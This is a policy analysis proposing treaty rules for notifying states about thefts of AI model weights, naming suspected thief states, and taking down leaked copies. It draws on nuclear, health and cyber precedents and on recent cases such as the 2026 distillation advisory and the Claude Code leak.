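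- **Its own law forbids disclosure.** The exception sets no limit on what that law may cover, so a parliament could classify every AI breach. A state normally cannot excuse a treaty violation by pointing to its own law, but here the treaty itself would provide the excuse. The problem could also arise by accident, since SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies that may receive a company's report.
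- **Disclosure would endanger the state.** News of a successful theft suggests to hostile intelligence services that the company's defences are weak. That is true of almost every breach.
- **Disclosure would endanger the weights.** Nearly any detail about how the thief got in could help the next one.

A lawyer for a concerned state would answer that the exception protects particular information and does not cancel the duty to inform. Governments can nearly always find something harmless to send. The lawyer's reading is the better one, but Article 6 sets no minimum, so the duty would still exist in law but have little practical use.

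Article 14(3) also excuses a state from providing information about criminal proceedings if the suspect and the nuclear material are both still in the country where the theft took place. Applied to weights, this exemption would cover a thief who stays in California and uses the stolen model to attack hospitals in Spain. The clause covers only the proceedings, but police may have learned most of the facts about the theft during the investigation. A rule on weights should make clear that opening a criminal case does not remove the duty to warn other states.

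### Narrowing the exception

The UN International Law Commission has written tighter exceptions. Article 14 of its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) lets a state withhold information "vital" to national security, but the state must cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. According to the draft commentary, this can include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm another state may face.

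The commentary also calls Article 14 a "narrow exception", and its list of the duties that the article limits does not include the duty to notify others of an emergency. This supports the view that secrecy can justify leaving details out of an emergency warning, but not failing to send one. Because the text of Article 14 does not contain that limit, a treaty on weights should state it expressly.

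Article 14 also lets states withhold information "concerning intellectual property". Copying that exception would be a serious mistake, because the weights are a company's most valuable intellectual property and almost every field in the notice concerns them. Article 19 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Law of Transboundary Aquifers* is a better model, since it excuses only information vital to national defence or security and keeps the good-faith duty.

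The EU goes further by listing specific grounds for delay. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, makers of software and connected devices report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws to a national response team, which passes each report to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the team delay sharing a report because of its contents only if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and labels such as TLP would not reduce the risks enough. One of four further conditions must apply. Two of them would suit weight breaches, namely that a fix is due within 72 hours or that the report contains enough detail for someone to exploit the flaw. If the team delays, it must immediately give the EU's cybersecurity agency its reasons and a date for sharing the report.

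The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 13–26)*, also has a broader exception for a member state's "essential interests". Unlike the CPPNM, it still guarantees a minimum of information in such cases. According to the European Commission regulation, the agency learns that a maker has sent a report, what general kind of product and exploit it concerns, and that the maker has invoked security grounds.

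The draft below combines a minimum with limited grounds for leaving things out.

> Security, secrecy or criminal proceedings do not excuse a State Party from sending the entry for all Parties. A permitted delay for an operation may only postpone it. A State Party may withhold a fact from its fuller notice only if sharing it would probably cause serious harm to national security or help someone steal, find or misuse weights, and limits on further sharing would not prevent this. It shall tell recipients which field is incomplete, on which ground, and when it will reconsider. If naming the field would reveal the secret, it shall state only that the notice is incomplete. If a State Party has reason to expect an attack in another State, it shall always give that State enough information to protect itself. Each State Party shall ensure that its law allows it to send notices and to keep those it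 receives confidential. A recipient may share information within the limits of the information's label, but shall not use a notice to obtain the weights or gain a commercial advantage.

Without paragraph 3, a recipient could not tell whether an empty field meant that the sender did not know or did not want to say. A government that left out the thief's location for good reason might then receive offers of help from many police forces. A government can comply with paragraph 4 by sending specific defensive advice, without revealing its sources. Paragraph 6 would make it a breach of the treaty for a spy agency to hunt for the file, though it will not stop an agency from doing so. It would also forbid a ministry to pass the news to its own country's AI company.

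### A model notice in two tiers

The example describes a fictional theft from an American company. The entry goes to every party and contains little that would do harm if it became public.

> **Entry for all Parties (TLP:GREEN), reference 2027/03**
>
> An intruder is confirmed to have had access to the weights of a general-purpose AI model between 1 and 10 March, and is suspected of copying them. The model could help with cyberattacks on essential services. Operators should install outstanding security updates and report unusual intrusions to their national cyber agency. This entry leaves out the model's name because it could help people find a copy. The United States will reconsider this on 14 March. Governments that need to know whether their services use the model can call the duty officer on the secure line.

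The states that the government has called directly also receive the fuller notice, within 72 hours of the company's report.

| Field | Fuller notice, reference 2027/03 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Model | [Name and version], which [company] still supplies to customers | AMBER |
| Time and system | Access from 1 to 10 March to a storage system in a commercial data centre | AMBER |
| Assumed cause | Suspected: a contractor's stolen password. AI companies should check contractor logins from the attached addresses | AMBER |
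| Copy | Suspected: the whole file, unencrypted | AMBER |
| File fingerprint | Attached | AMBER, hosting platforms only |
| Dangerous capabilities | Could help amateurs find flaws in hospital and banking software. No significant help with biological weapons | AMBER |
| Safeguards | A skilled team could remove them within days | AMBER+STRICT |
| Steps taken | The company has closed the account and changed its passwords | AMBER |
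| Location of the copy | Suspected: a rented server, address attached. Sent to Singapore only | RED |
| Expected development | Sale possible within weeks. Open models may match this one in about four months | AMBER |
| Help requested | Preserve server and payment records linked to the attached addresses | AMBER |
| Next update | By 12 April, or within 24 hours of finding an important error | AMBER |

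If the entry leaves out the model's name, a small country that the government did not call may rely on the model without knowing it is the stolen one, and its officials have to telephone to find out. The government should add the name as soon as the file is public or the company has announced the theft.

Under Article 4 of the Early Notification Convention, any party can obtain the full details of an accident from the IAEA by asking. A similar rule for model weights would open the second tier to every party, including a government that had ordered the theft. Requests should instead go to the notifying state, which can answer field by field. Most states that ask will need only a truthful answer to a question like "Do our hospitals use this model?"

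## Deciding whether to name the suspected thief state

The government that ordered a theft of model weights may be a party to the treaty and therefore entitled to receive the notice. Once it learned that investigators had found the intrusion, its hackers could erase their traces, move the stolen weights or use the model before other countries had repaired their networks.

A neutral notice, which names no suspect, often gives the thief state little new information. The company will usually have shut the intruder out already, and a competent intelligence service will notice that it has lost access. Naming the suspect would give away more, because the thief state would also learn that investigators had traced the theft to it.

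### Leaving the suspect off the distribution list

Sending the notice to every party except the suspect would rarely work for the short entry meant for all parties. In a treaty with 136 parties, 134 other governments would still receive it, so leaving out the suspect would barely reduce the chance of a leak.

Even if no one leaked the withheld entry, a government that received entries 2027/02 and 2027/04 but not 2027/03 could guess that it was under suspicion. If the suspicion was wrong, hospitals in an innocent country would have received no warning.

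Excluding the suspected state makes more sense for the fuller notice, which goes to only a few governments and is less likely to leak. Most other parties do not receive that notice either. If the suspect asks for details, the notifying state can answer without revealing how investigators are tracking the stolen copy.

### What a name would add

Naming the suspected state helps recipients decide whom to trust. A ministry might be about to share its network logs with a foreign cyber agency whose government ordered the theft, and only a name or a very strong hint would stop the ministry. Naming the state also helps governments prepare, because they can study how its hackers usually work and which targets they prefer.

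Most recipients could prepare nearly as well without knowing which state is suspected. They need to know whether the thief can run the model at full scale, which networks it may attack and what traces its tools leave, and a notice can include all of this without naming a country.

The other argument for naming is deterrence. In *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kastelic (2022) explains that an accusation can damage a state's reputation and show that its hackers are not anonymous, but adds that researchers seriously dispute whether such damage changes states' behaviour. The argument is weaker for stolen weights, because the thief keeps the model even if its reputation suffers.

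Attribution, a judgement about who carried out a theft, can also have legal consequences. If the theft broke international law, the victim state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop and repair the damage. This gives the victim state a reason to establish who was responsible, but it can do so after warning everyone.

### How long attribution takes

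Three well-known operations show how long governments have taken to accuse another state in public.

| Operation | Came to light | Official attribution | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive attack on Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | The FBI named North Korea on 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| Malicious code in SolarWinds software updates | 13 December 2020 | The White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April 2021 | 123 |
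| Attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers | 2 March 2021 | The United States and its allies blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security on 19 July 2021 | 139 |

Even the fastest of these would have missed a 24-hour warning deadline by more than three weeks. The other two took about four months, and by then an open-weight model may have caught up with the stolen one.

These intervals overstate how long officials needed to form a view, because governments also spent time agreeing on what to say and with whom. US agencies described the SolarWinds hackers as "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January 2021, after 23 days. Microsoft linked the Exchange attacks to a group in China on the day it disclosed them. A cautious judgement may therefore be possible within days or weeks, but treaty drafters cannot count on it. Kastelic quotes the security company Kaspersky as saying that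 profiling attackers can take years. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

### Mistakes, sources and crises

Investigators may accuse the wrong state. Hackers can work through other people's computers or plant false clues, and Kastelic warns that officials may also reach a conclusion before the technical work is complete. If an agency names a state whenever it is 80 per cent confident, and is right that often, the chance that at least one of five accusations is false is about 67 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, it is still about 23 per cent.

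Officials might wrongly attribute any successful theft from a developer at RAND's security level 3 to a state. Both leading American developers may be slightly below that level, and a criminal could bribe an employee or get lucky. The company may also prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service, because losing the weights to one looks less negligent than losing them to an amateur with a stolen password.

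A government can reduce the danger of naming the wrong state by saying how confident it is and correcting errors, but a correction comes too late if a state it notified has already expelled diplomats or imposed sanctions. Under the law Kastelic describes, countermeasures against an innocent state are unlawful.

Naming the suspected state can also expose an intelligence source. If a government confidently names a foreign unit two days after a theft, the thief may infer that somebody inside the unit talked or that a rival intercepted its messages. The government could keep its evidence secret, but then few states outside its close allies would have much reason to believe the accusation.

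Finally, an accusation may worsen a crisis. A private accusation strains relations less than a public one, according to Kastelic, and lets both sides dispute the evidence out of public view. Saying nothing is also risky, because a government that secretly believes a rival has stolen a dangerous model may act on that belief without hearing the rival's answer.

### The advisory of September 2026

Recent US accusations of distillation have differed in whom they name. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to a House committee, according to written testimony by Mahmood. A White House memo in April accused actors "principally based in China" but named no company, Even Keel News (2026) reported. A State Department cable then named several companies and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. The cable was internal, but it reached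 the press, including TechRadar.

On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, publicly accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies labelled it TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could share it.

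The advisory says the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Its attribution section repeats the point as "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither sentence gives the basis for the claim or says that the government ordered or helped the campaigns.

That distinction matters in law because a state is responsible for what its own agencies do and for what private groups do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Kastelic notes that courts have disagreed about how much control is enough, but awareness alone would not meet either of the tests he describes. A casual reader of the advisory could easily miss the distinction and conclude that the US government had accused China itself of theft.

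The advisory also shows how detail can help the accused. It says DeepSeek took data from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. This is most likely a careless mistake in the dates, and it does not refute the wider accusation, but a government accused in a treaty notice would certainly point to such a mistake.

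#### China's response

China replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China" and called for more cooperation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

The commerce ministry gave a longer answer, which the state news agency Xinhua published in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and said distillation was a common technique that American companies also used, including on Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but offered "constructive and professional discussions".

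The ministry could argue that distillation was normal business. A government accused of copying weights from a company's private servers could not argue that, so it would probably deny the accusation and demand to see the evidence.

The accusation came weeks before a planned meeting of the two presidents (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The summit still took place and led to the agreement on a direct channel for AI incidents, so naming a suspect need not end cooperation. But the agencies had accused companies rather than the Chinese state, and both presidents had other reasons to meet. Accusing Chinese spies of stealing a frontier model would put more strain on cooperation.

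#### Did naming deter anyone?

There is little sign that it did. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), found in November that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. Some of those documents may be older than the advisory, so the review is not conclusive.

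Practical obstacles seem to have had more effect. The News International reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's technical blocks, together with new US limits on access to overseas data centres, were delaying releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it lost all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). By mid-October the US government had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, so the case offers little evidence about naming backed by heavy sanctions. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows the debate.

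### What UN norms ask of an accuser

In 2021 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, explained how states should apply voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Under norm 13(b), a state that suffers a cyber incident should consider "all relevant information", including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The experts encourage the victim state to consult the state whose territory the activity seems to come from, and to support its assessment with substantiated facts.

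According to other passages, evidence that an attack came from a state's territory or computers may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and accusations that a state organised or carried out wrongful acts "should be substantiated". This is an expectation rather than a legal duty, and Kastelic notes that international law does not oblige a victim to reveal its evidence.

A government can warn other states before it decides whether to name a suspect. A notice that describes the theft without naming a state makes no accusation, so the government can send it within 24 hours and consult the suspected state later.

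The norms complicate leaving a suspected state out of the notification. The experts say that an affected state should notify the state the activity comes from. They add that such a notice does not imply guilt, and that acknowledging it does not mean agreeing with it. If the stolen file is on a server in the suspect's country, the norm therefore favours telling the government that may have ordered the theft.

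The notifying state could ask that government to preserve the server, giving its address but not saying how investigators found it. Prompt help would be some evidence of innocence, though a refusal would not prove guilt. If officials have good reason to think the request would lead somebody to wipe the server, they should be able to send only a general warning without the address.

### Four rules compared

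A treaty could forbid naming the suspected state, allow it only in a confidential annex, defer it to a later statement, or have states describe the technical traces instead. The best choice depends on who the thief is.

| Rule | Thief state is a party | Thief state is not a party | Thief is a criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never name** | Avoids a public quarrel, but other parties may share evidence with the thief | Avoids a quarrel, but parties may still trust the thief in other dealings | Foreign police do not know whom to look for |
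| **Confidential annex** | Warns those in most danger, if the sender can leave out the thief and its close allies | Works best, because the thief has no right to ask for the annex | Lets police act on aliases and payment records before the group hears |
| **Later statement** | The accused can answer, but recipients may wait months for the name | Same delay, and the accused has no treaty procedure for replying | An indictment may serve the purpose, but the group may have sold the file by then |
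| **Traces only** | Every recipient can search its networks, but the thief learns what to change | Same benefit, and the thief sees the traces only if they leak | Very useful to hosting companies and police until the group changes its tools |

An absolute ban on naming the suspected state would be the easiest rule for rivals to accept. But it would also stop a government from telling an ally that the agency helping the ally investigate works for the thief. That harm outweighs the benefit of easier agreement, and governments would ignore the ban in important cases.

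The annex solves that problem, but a secret list of suspects could be used to spread rumours that the accused never gets to answer. The annex should go only to governments that would act differently if they knew the name. Messages to many diplomats also seldom stay private, as the State Department cable illustrates.

Naming the suspected state in a later statement is the fairest option because it leaves time to gather evidence and hear that state's reply. A later statement alone is too slow to protect anyone, but technical traces of the theft can be ready to share within the 72 hours allowed for the fuller notice. Sharing traces without naming the state does not always hide the suspicion, because experts may recognise its hackers from the tools they used. The experts may also be wrong, since criminals sometimes imitate a state's tools.

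The label "criminal group" can also mislead, because a gang may work for an intelligence service, sell to one, or operate in a country whose police leave it alone. The notifying state can name the gang without making any claim about the government.

### A rule in stages

The draft below puts traces of the theft in the notice, names the suspected state in a confidential message to the few governments that need the name, and leaves public accusations to a separate procedure.

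> A State Party need not identify who carried out a weight breach, and shall not delay a notice to do so. Neither the entry for all Parties nor the fuller notice shall name a suspected State. The fuller notice may name a criminal group, and shall include technical traces that help recipients recognise the intruder, subject to the rules on withholding facts. A State Party may name a suspected State in a separate confidential message to any State that needs the name to protect itself. The message shall give the sender's level of confidence, the type of evidence, and whether the sender believes the suspected State carried out, directed, supported or only knew of the theft. A State Party may withhold from a suspected State any fact that would help it hide or exploit the theft, but shall record its reasons for withholding the fact for the independent reviewer. It shall still send the suspected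 State the entry and enough information to protect that State's people. Before publicly accusing a State, a State Party shall give it a summary of the evidence and 14 days to reply, unless an earlier statement is necessary to prevent serious harm. A State Party that loses confidence in a name it has given shall tell every recipient within 24 hours.

Paragraph 3 would have made the September advisory clearer, because readers are unlikely to mistake "only knew" for "directed". Paragraph 4 applies only to the suspected state. Paragraph 5 goes further than the UN norms, which encourage consultation but set no period for it. Governments that value their freedom to accuse may reject paragraph 5. If they do, the consultation period could become a recommendation without weakening the rest of the rule.

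The accused state may dispute the evidence, and smaller states often cannot check it. Kastelic describes proposals for an independent international body that would examine the technical facts without ruling on legal responsibility. Such a body would be too slow for the first notice, but it could review a later accusation. States have shown limited interest so far. Japan has expressed reservations, while Pakistan favours a common approach under the UN. For a weight breach, the body would also need the developer's logs, which the company and its government might be reluctant to show to inspectors from rival states.

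## After the notice: containing and taking down copies

A government that receives a notice may be able to seize a server, protect the systems the model could attack, or make a website remove a copy of the weights. The CPPNM requires states to help each other after a theft, while the IHR rely mostly on advice.

### Binding help and non-binding advice

The CPPNM requires states to help recover stolen material "to the maximum feasible extent" (Centre for International Law text), and the states concerned must "ensure the return" of whatever they recover. Under Article 2A, each state's protection system must aim to locate missing material quickly and, where appropriate, recover it.

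After declaring an international health emergency, WHO's Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the World Health Assembly text defines as "non-binding advice". For travellers, these can range from no special measures to quarantine or refusal of entry. The Director-General must consider the views of the states directly concerned, the scientific evidence, and whether a less restrictive measure would protect health equally well. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, by up to three months at a time.

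A treaty on weights needs both compulsory help and optional advice. Only the state where a server is located can seize it, so states should be required to help with known copies. Advice on defences should stay optional, because a hospital's technicians know better than a foreign official which machines they can safely disconnect. It should also expire, as WHO's does, since a stolen model's advantage over open models may last only a few months.

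### What could replace return

Returning stolen weights achieves little, because the thief may have other copies and the company still has the original. Five other measures could achieve some of what returning stolen plutonium does.

| Measure | Who acts | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Hosting sites | Ends downloads from a known address | People who already have the file keep it |
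| Fingerprint blocking | Hosting sites | Stops exact copies from reappearing | Any change to the file changes its fingerprint |
| Alerts | Cloud providers | May reveal an account that is running the model | A thief with enough chips does not need a cloud provider |
| Deletion with a declaration | Anyone found with a copy | Destroys a known copy and creates a record | Nobody can prove that no other copy exists |
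| Defences | Likely targets | Reduce the harm that the model can do | Repairs take time |

A deletion declaration would require the holder to list every device that held the file and everyone who received it, with a penalty for lying. An outside examiner could check the listed devices but not hidden ones. Police rarely need to keep an exact copy as evidence, because a record of its digital fingerprint shows that it matched the company's original.

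### The legal basis for a takedown

After a public leak, the quickest tool today is a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. Meta used such notices after the LLaMA leak, while Mistral left Miqu online.

Copyright may not protect model weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, are generally not copyrightable, and weights are numbers calculated by a computer program. American copyright also requires a human author, and courts have not settled how much human input is enough when AI helps write code (Ball, 2026, *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*). A developer could argue that its engineers shaped the weights by choosing the data and the training method, but a public-safety measure should not depend on winning that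 argument.

The alternative is a new power modelled on *Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which lets national authorities order websites to remove terrorist content within one hour. The regulation covers material such as incitement to attacks and instructions for making weapons for terrorism, so it would not ordinarily apply to a general-purpose model. It binds any host that offers services in the EU, wherever the host is based.

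| | DMCA notice to GitHub | EU removal order |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The copyright owner or its agent | A national authority |
| Time allowed | No fixed number of hours | One hour |
| If the uploader objects | GitHub restores the file in 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues | For an order from another country, the authority in the host's country rules within 72 hours |
| Publicity | GitHub publishes the notice | The authority can tell the host not to disclose the removal |

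GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* sometimes gives a user about one business day to edit a repository before any takedown. That is reasonable in an ordinary copyright dispute but far too slow for a leaked frontier model. Automatic restoration is also the wrong default, because a host can undo a mistaken removal but cannot recall copies downloaded after a mistaken restoration.

### A removal order, step by step

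Suppose an employee posts the weights of a listed model on a public hosting site, and the company notices at 9 a.m. An order based on the EU rules could work as follows.

1. The company calculates the posted file's fingerprint, finds that it matches the original, and sends the fingerprint and the web address to its government.
2. Police ask the host to remove the file voluntarily while officials prepare an order.
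3. At 10 a.m. an official signs the order, which gives the exact address, the fingerprint, the legal basis, the reasons and the way to object.
4. The official sends it to the host's emergency contact through a channel that proves who sent it, with a copy to the government of the host's country.
5. By 11 a.m. the host disables access and reports the time. If a technical fault prevents this, the host explains the problem, and the hour starts once the fault is fixed.
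6. The host searches its service for the same fingerprint and blocks new uploads of the file.
7. The host or the uploader has 48 hours to request a review. The reviewing authority decides within 72 hours of the request, and the host restores the file if the order was wrong.

The fingerprint search goes beyond an EU order, which identifies content mainly by its address. Except in an emergency, EU officials must explain the procedure to a host at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. Governments could avoid that delay by briefing the main model-hosting sites before any leak.

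German figures on terrorist content suggest that hosts usually cooperate. The federal police issued 245 removal orders in 2025, 203 of them to hosts outside Germany, and only two (0.8 per cent) went unfulfilled, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). They also sent 29,792 non-binding requests, and hosts complied with more than nine in ten. Orders fell from 482 in 2024 because hosts removed more material at the request stage, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). This supports sending a request first, though hosts may be less willing to remove a famous AI model than terrorist propaganda.

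An hour is short enough to make a difference. A large open model listed on one download site in 2026 was 765 gigabytes, which takes about 17 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Removing a leaked model of that size after two hours would stop nearly every home user from finishing the download. A rented server with a connection a hundred times faster needs about ten minutes. Fast removal therefore works best against amateurs, who may gain the most from a leaked model.

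### The Claude Code leak

The best-documented recent takedown involved software rather than weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code for Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that users copied it across GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data was exposed.

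Anthropic's takedown request after the Claude Code leak temporarily disabled about 8,100 repositories, the project folders in which GitHub users keep code (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). Many were legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Within hours, the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies.

GitHub's way of handling copies probably contributed to the mistake. After an earlier notice from Anthropic, GitHub (2025) recorded that it had acted against all 15 repositories in a linked network because users were still copying the original. This method catches new copies quickly, but in 2026 the network seems to have included thousands of innocent projects. Broad removals are common. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub processed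 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 repositories, an average of about 18 per notice.

The takedown also failed to remove the program's ideas. The developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in another programming language. The new version, Claw-Code, attracted 100,000 bookmarks and was still online when Jenkins wrote at the end of April. Ball notes that copyright protects code only as written, so someone who studies a program and writes a similar one generally does not infringe. Jenkins is less sure this rewrite was lawful, because it may count as an adaptation of the original.

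Taking down weights would be easier in one respect, because nobody can rewrite them overnight in the same way. But people can easily alter weights while keeping most of the model's capabilities.

### Altered copies and peer-to-peer sharing

A file's fingerprint changes completely if one number in the file changes, and users often alter models for ordinary reasons, such as compressing them to run on cheaper computers. The download site described in Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* listed one open model at 56 gigabytes and another group's compressed version at 12. A host that blocked the first file's fingerprint would not recognise the second. The host could compare samples of the numbers in the files or test how a suspected copy answers set questions, but both methods take longer and produce more mistakes.

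Users can also hide what a file is. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 image models that imitated real people. Volunteers re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave the volunteers time to organise. They also built a website where anyone could enter a deleted model's fingerprint and find a new copy. This is another reason to share the fingerprints in a notice only with hosting platforms.

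Peer-to-peer sharing is even harder to stop, because users download pieces of the file from each other and no single company can remove it. But a file remains available only while somebody shares it, so Pirate Face, which offers openly licensed models this way, exaggerates when it promises links that "can never be taken down". The site showed only one person sharing the 765-gigabyte model. A leaked frontier model would probably have many more people sharing it, at least at first.

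Police can order known sharers to stop and can ask search sites to remove links, but they cannot find every sharer. Microsoft withdrew its WizardLM 2 model within hours of releasing it in 2024, but users had already reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

The EU regulation does not apply to private copies, because it covers only material available to the public and excludes private messages and cloud infrastructure. If a thief keeps the weights on a rented server, the notifying state needs police in the country where the server is located to seize it. Cloud providers can help by checking accounts linked to the thief's addresses or payments, but many cannot read a customer's encrypted files.

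### When a foreign intelligence service keeps the file

Hosting sites and friendly police cannot remove a copy held in a foreign intelligence service's own data centre. The service could sign a declaration that it had deleted the copy, but other states could not check this. The declaration would still have some value, because proof that the service later used the model would also prove that its government had lied.

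Other states can prepare only for the model's known abilities. If it is good at finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals can spend the first day installing outstanding updates, disconnecting equipment that does not need the internet and checking that they can restore records from offline backups. Over the following weeks, security teams can run a legitimate version of the model on copies of their systems, repair the flaws it finds and test again.

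After the July 2026 hack, OpenAI argued that models skilled at hacking can help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the argument is particularly strong when defenders can use the same model as the thief.

They can do this only if the company lets them. Willison argues that unequal access to capable models is already making it harder to secure software. A thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, while the version available to a hospital may refuse to look for exploitable flaws. The company's government should therefore require it to give threatened states access for security testing. To prevent misuse, the company's staff could run the tests on isolated copies of a recipient's systems and report only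 the flaws they find there.

Finding flaws is quicker than repairing them. If tests find 200 flaws and a hospital network can repair 10 a week, the repairs will take 20 weeks. Open models may match the stolen one after about 17 weeks. Many more people could then find the remaining flaws, so the last repairs become more urgent. Defensive work is therefore worth starting even when investigators are unsure whether anyone copied the weights.

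### Free expression and open research

A government that can order a website to delete a file within an hour could misuse that power or apply it carelessly. The Claude Code takedown disabled thousands of legitimate projects. In Germany, all six objections to removal orders in 2025 succeeded, and other wrongful orders may have gone unchallenged. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA, found that efforts to remove terrorist content can disproportionately affect groups such as Muslims and Arabic speakers, and suggested outside oversight of removal orders.

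An order to remove one identified file leaves less room for bias than an order to remove "terrorist content", because officials do not have to interpret what somebody meant. Officials could still abuse such an order by claiming that a rival's openly released model contained stolen weights. Issuing one should therefore require evidence that the file came from a weight breach, and an independent reviewer should be able to cancel it. American courts might treat these orders as restrictions on speech, so the United States may need a judge to approve each one.

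Researchers also object that outsiders who examine leaked weights may discover dangers that the company missed or concealed. The EU regulation exempts material that people publish for research, education or journalism, but a similar exemption for complete weights would let anyone post a dangerous model by claiming it was for research. Takedown rules for weights should instead exempt test results, criticism and news reports, and a government testing body should give outside researchers supervised access to the model itself.

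### Duties of effort and duties of result

A duty of result requires a state to achieve something, while a duty of effort requires it only to try. The CPPNM combines them by requiring states to help as far as feasible and to ensure the return of any material they recover. Honest governments would refuse a duty to remove every copy of leaked weights because they could not fulfil it, but a duty only to do what is feasible would let a reluctant government do almost nothing.

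The best division is to require results for steps that a government controls and effort for everything else.

> (1) A State Party that receives a public copy's address and evidence that the copy comes from a weight breach shall, within four hours, order any host under its jurisdiction to disable access within one hour. (2) A State Party shall answer any other request for help within 24 hours, stating what it will do or why it cannot help. (3) It shall make every reasonable effort to find and delete other copies on its territory and report what it has done. (4) The host or uploader may seek an independent review, which shall take no more than 72 hours, and the file shall stay offline during the review. The order shall expire once openly published models match the leaked one in every dangerous ability. (5) The notifying State shall ensure that the company gives States at risk supervised access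 to the model, free of charge, for defensive testing.

Paragraph 2 adapts the CPPNM's rule on sabotage, under which a state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can assist and on what terms. A prompt refusal would at least let the notifying state look for help elsewhere.

Even well-resourced governments may make little use of removal powers. By the end of 2023, 23 EU members had named an authority to issue removal orders under the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, but the European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 orders from only six of them. Some of the others may have relied on voluntary requests or had nothing to remove. In February 2026 the Commission announced that it would complete its evaluation of the regulation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, 2026), and that evaluation may show more clearly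 why use was so uneven.

For many poorer states, repairing software will be a much heavier burden than removing copies. A country with no large hosting site may never need to issue a removal order, but its hospitals still have to fix their software. The IHR give states five years to build the required health capacities, with a possible two-year extension and, in exceptional cases, up to two more. Nine years would be far too long to wait for defences against AI. Neighbouring states could speed up the work by sharing a technical team, and the secretariat could provide ready-made orders and repair guides. The company that lost the weights should pay for the defensive testing, since its security failure made the testing necessary.

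## Why states stay silent and what makes them report

Even if a treaty specifies what a government must report, when and to whom, the government may still decide that silence is safer. States must already report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks to other states or international bodies. Three recent cases show how those duties work when reporting would be embarrassing or expensive.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

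In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission that is not normally present in air. *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, counted at least fourteen affected countries and found no danger to health in any of them. Simulations by several European institutes pointed to a source in the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent nuclear fuel.

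The IAEA asked its 43 member states in the region about the 2017 ruthenium release, and none reported an event that could explain it (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*). Rosatom, the state company that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its sites. Russia's weather service had recorded pollution at 986 times the usual level near Mayak, according to the news report *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). The IAEA concluded that it could not identify the location of the release "without factual reporting from a State", as quoted by Safecast, a group that monitors radiation.

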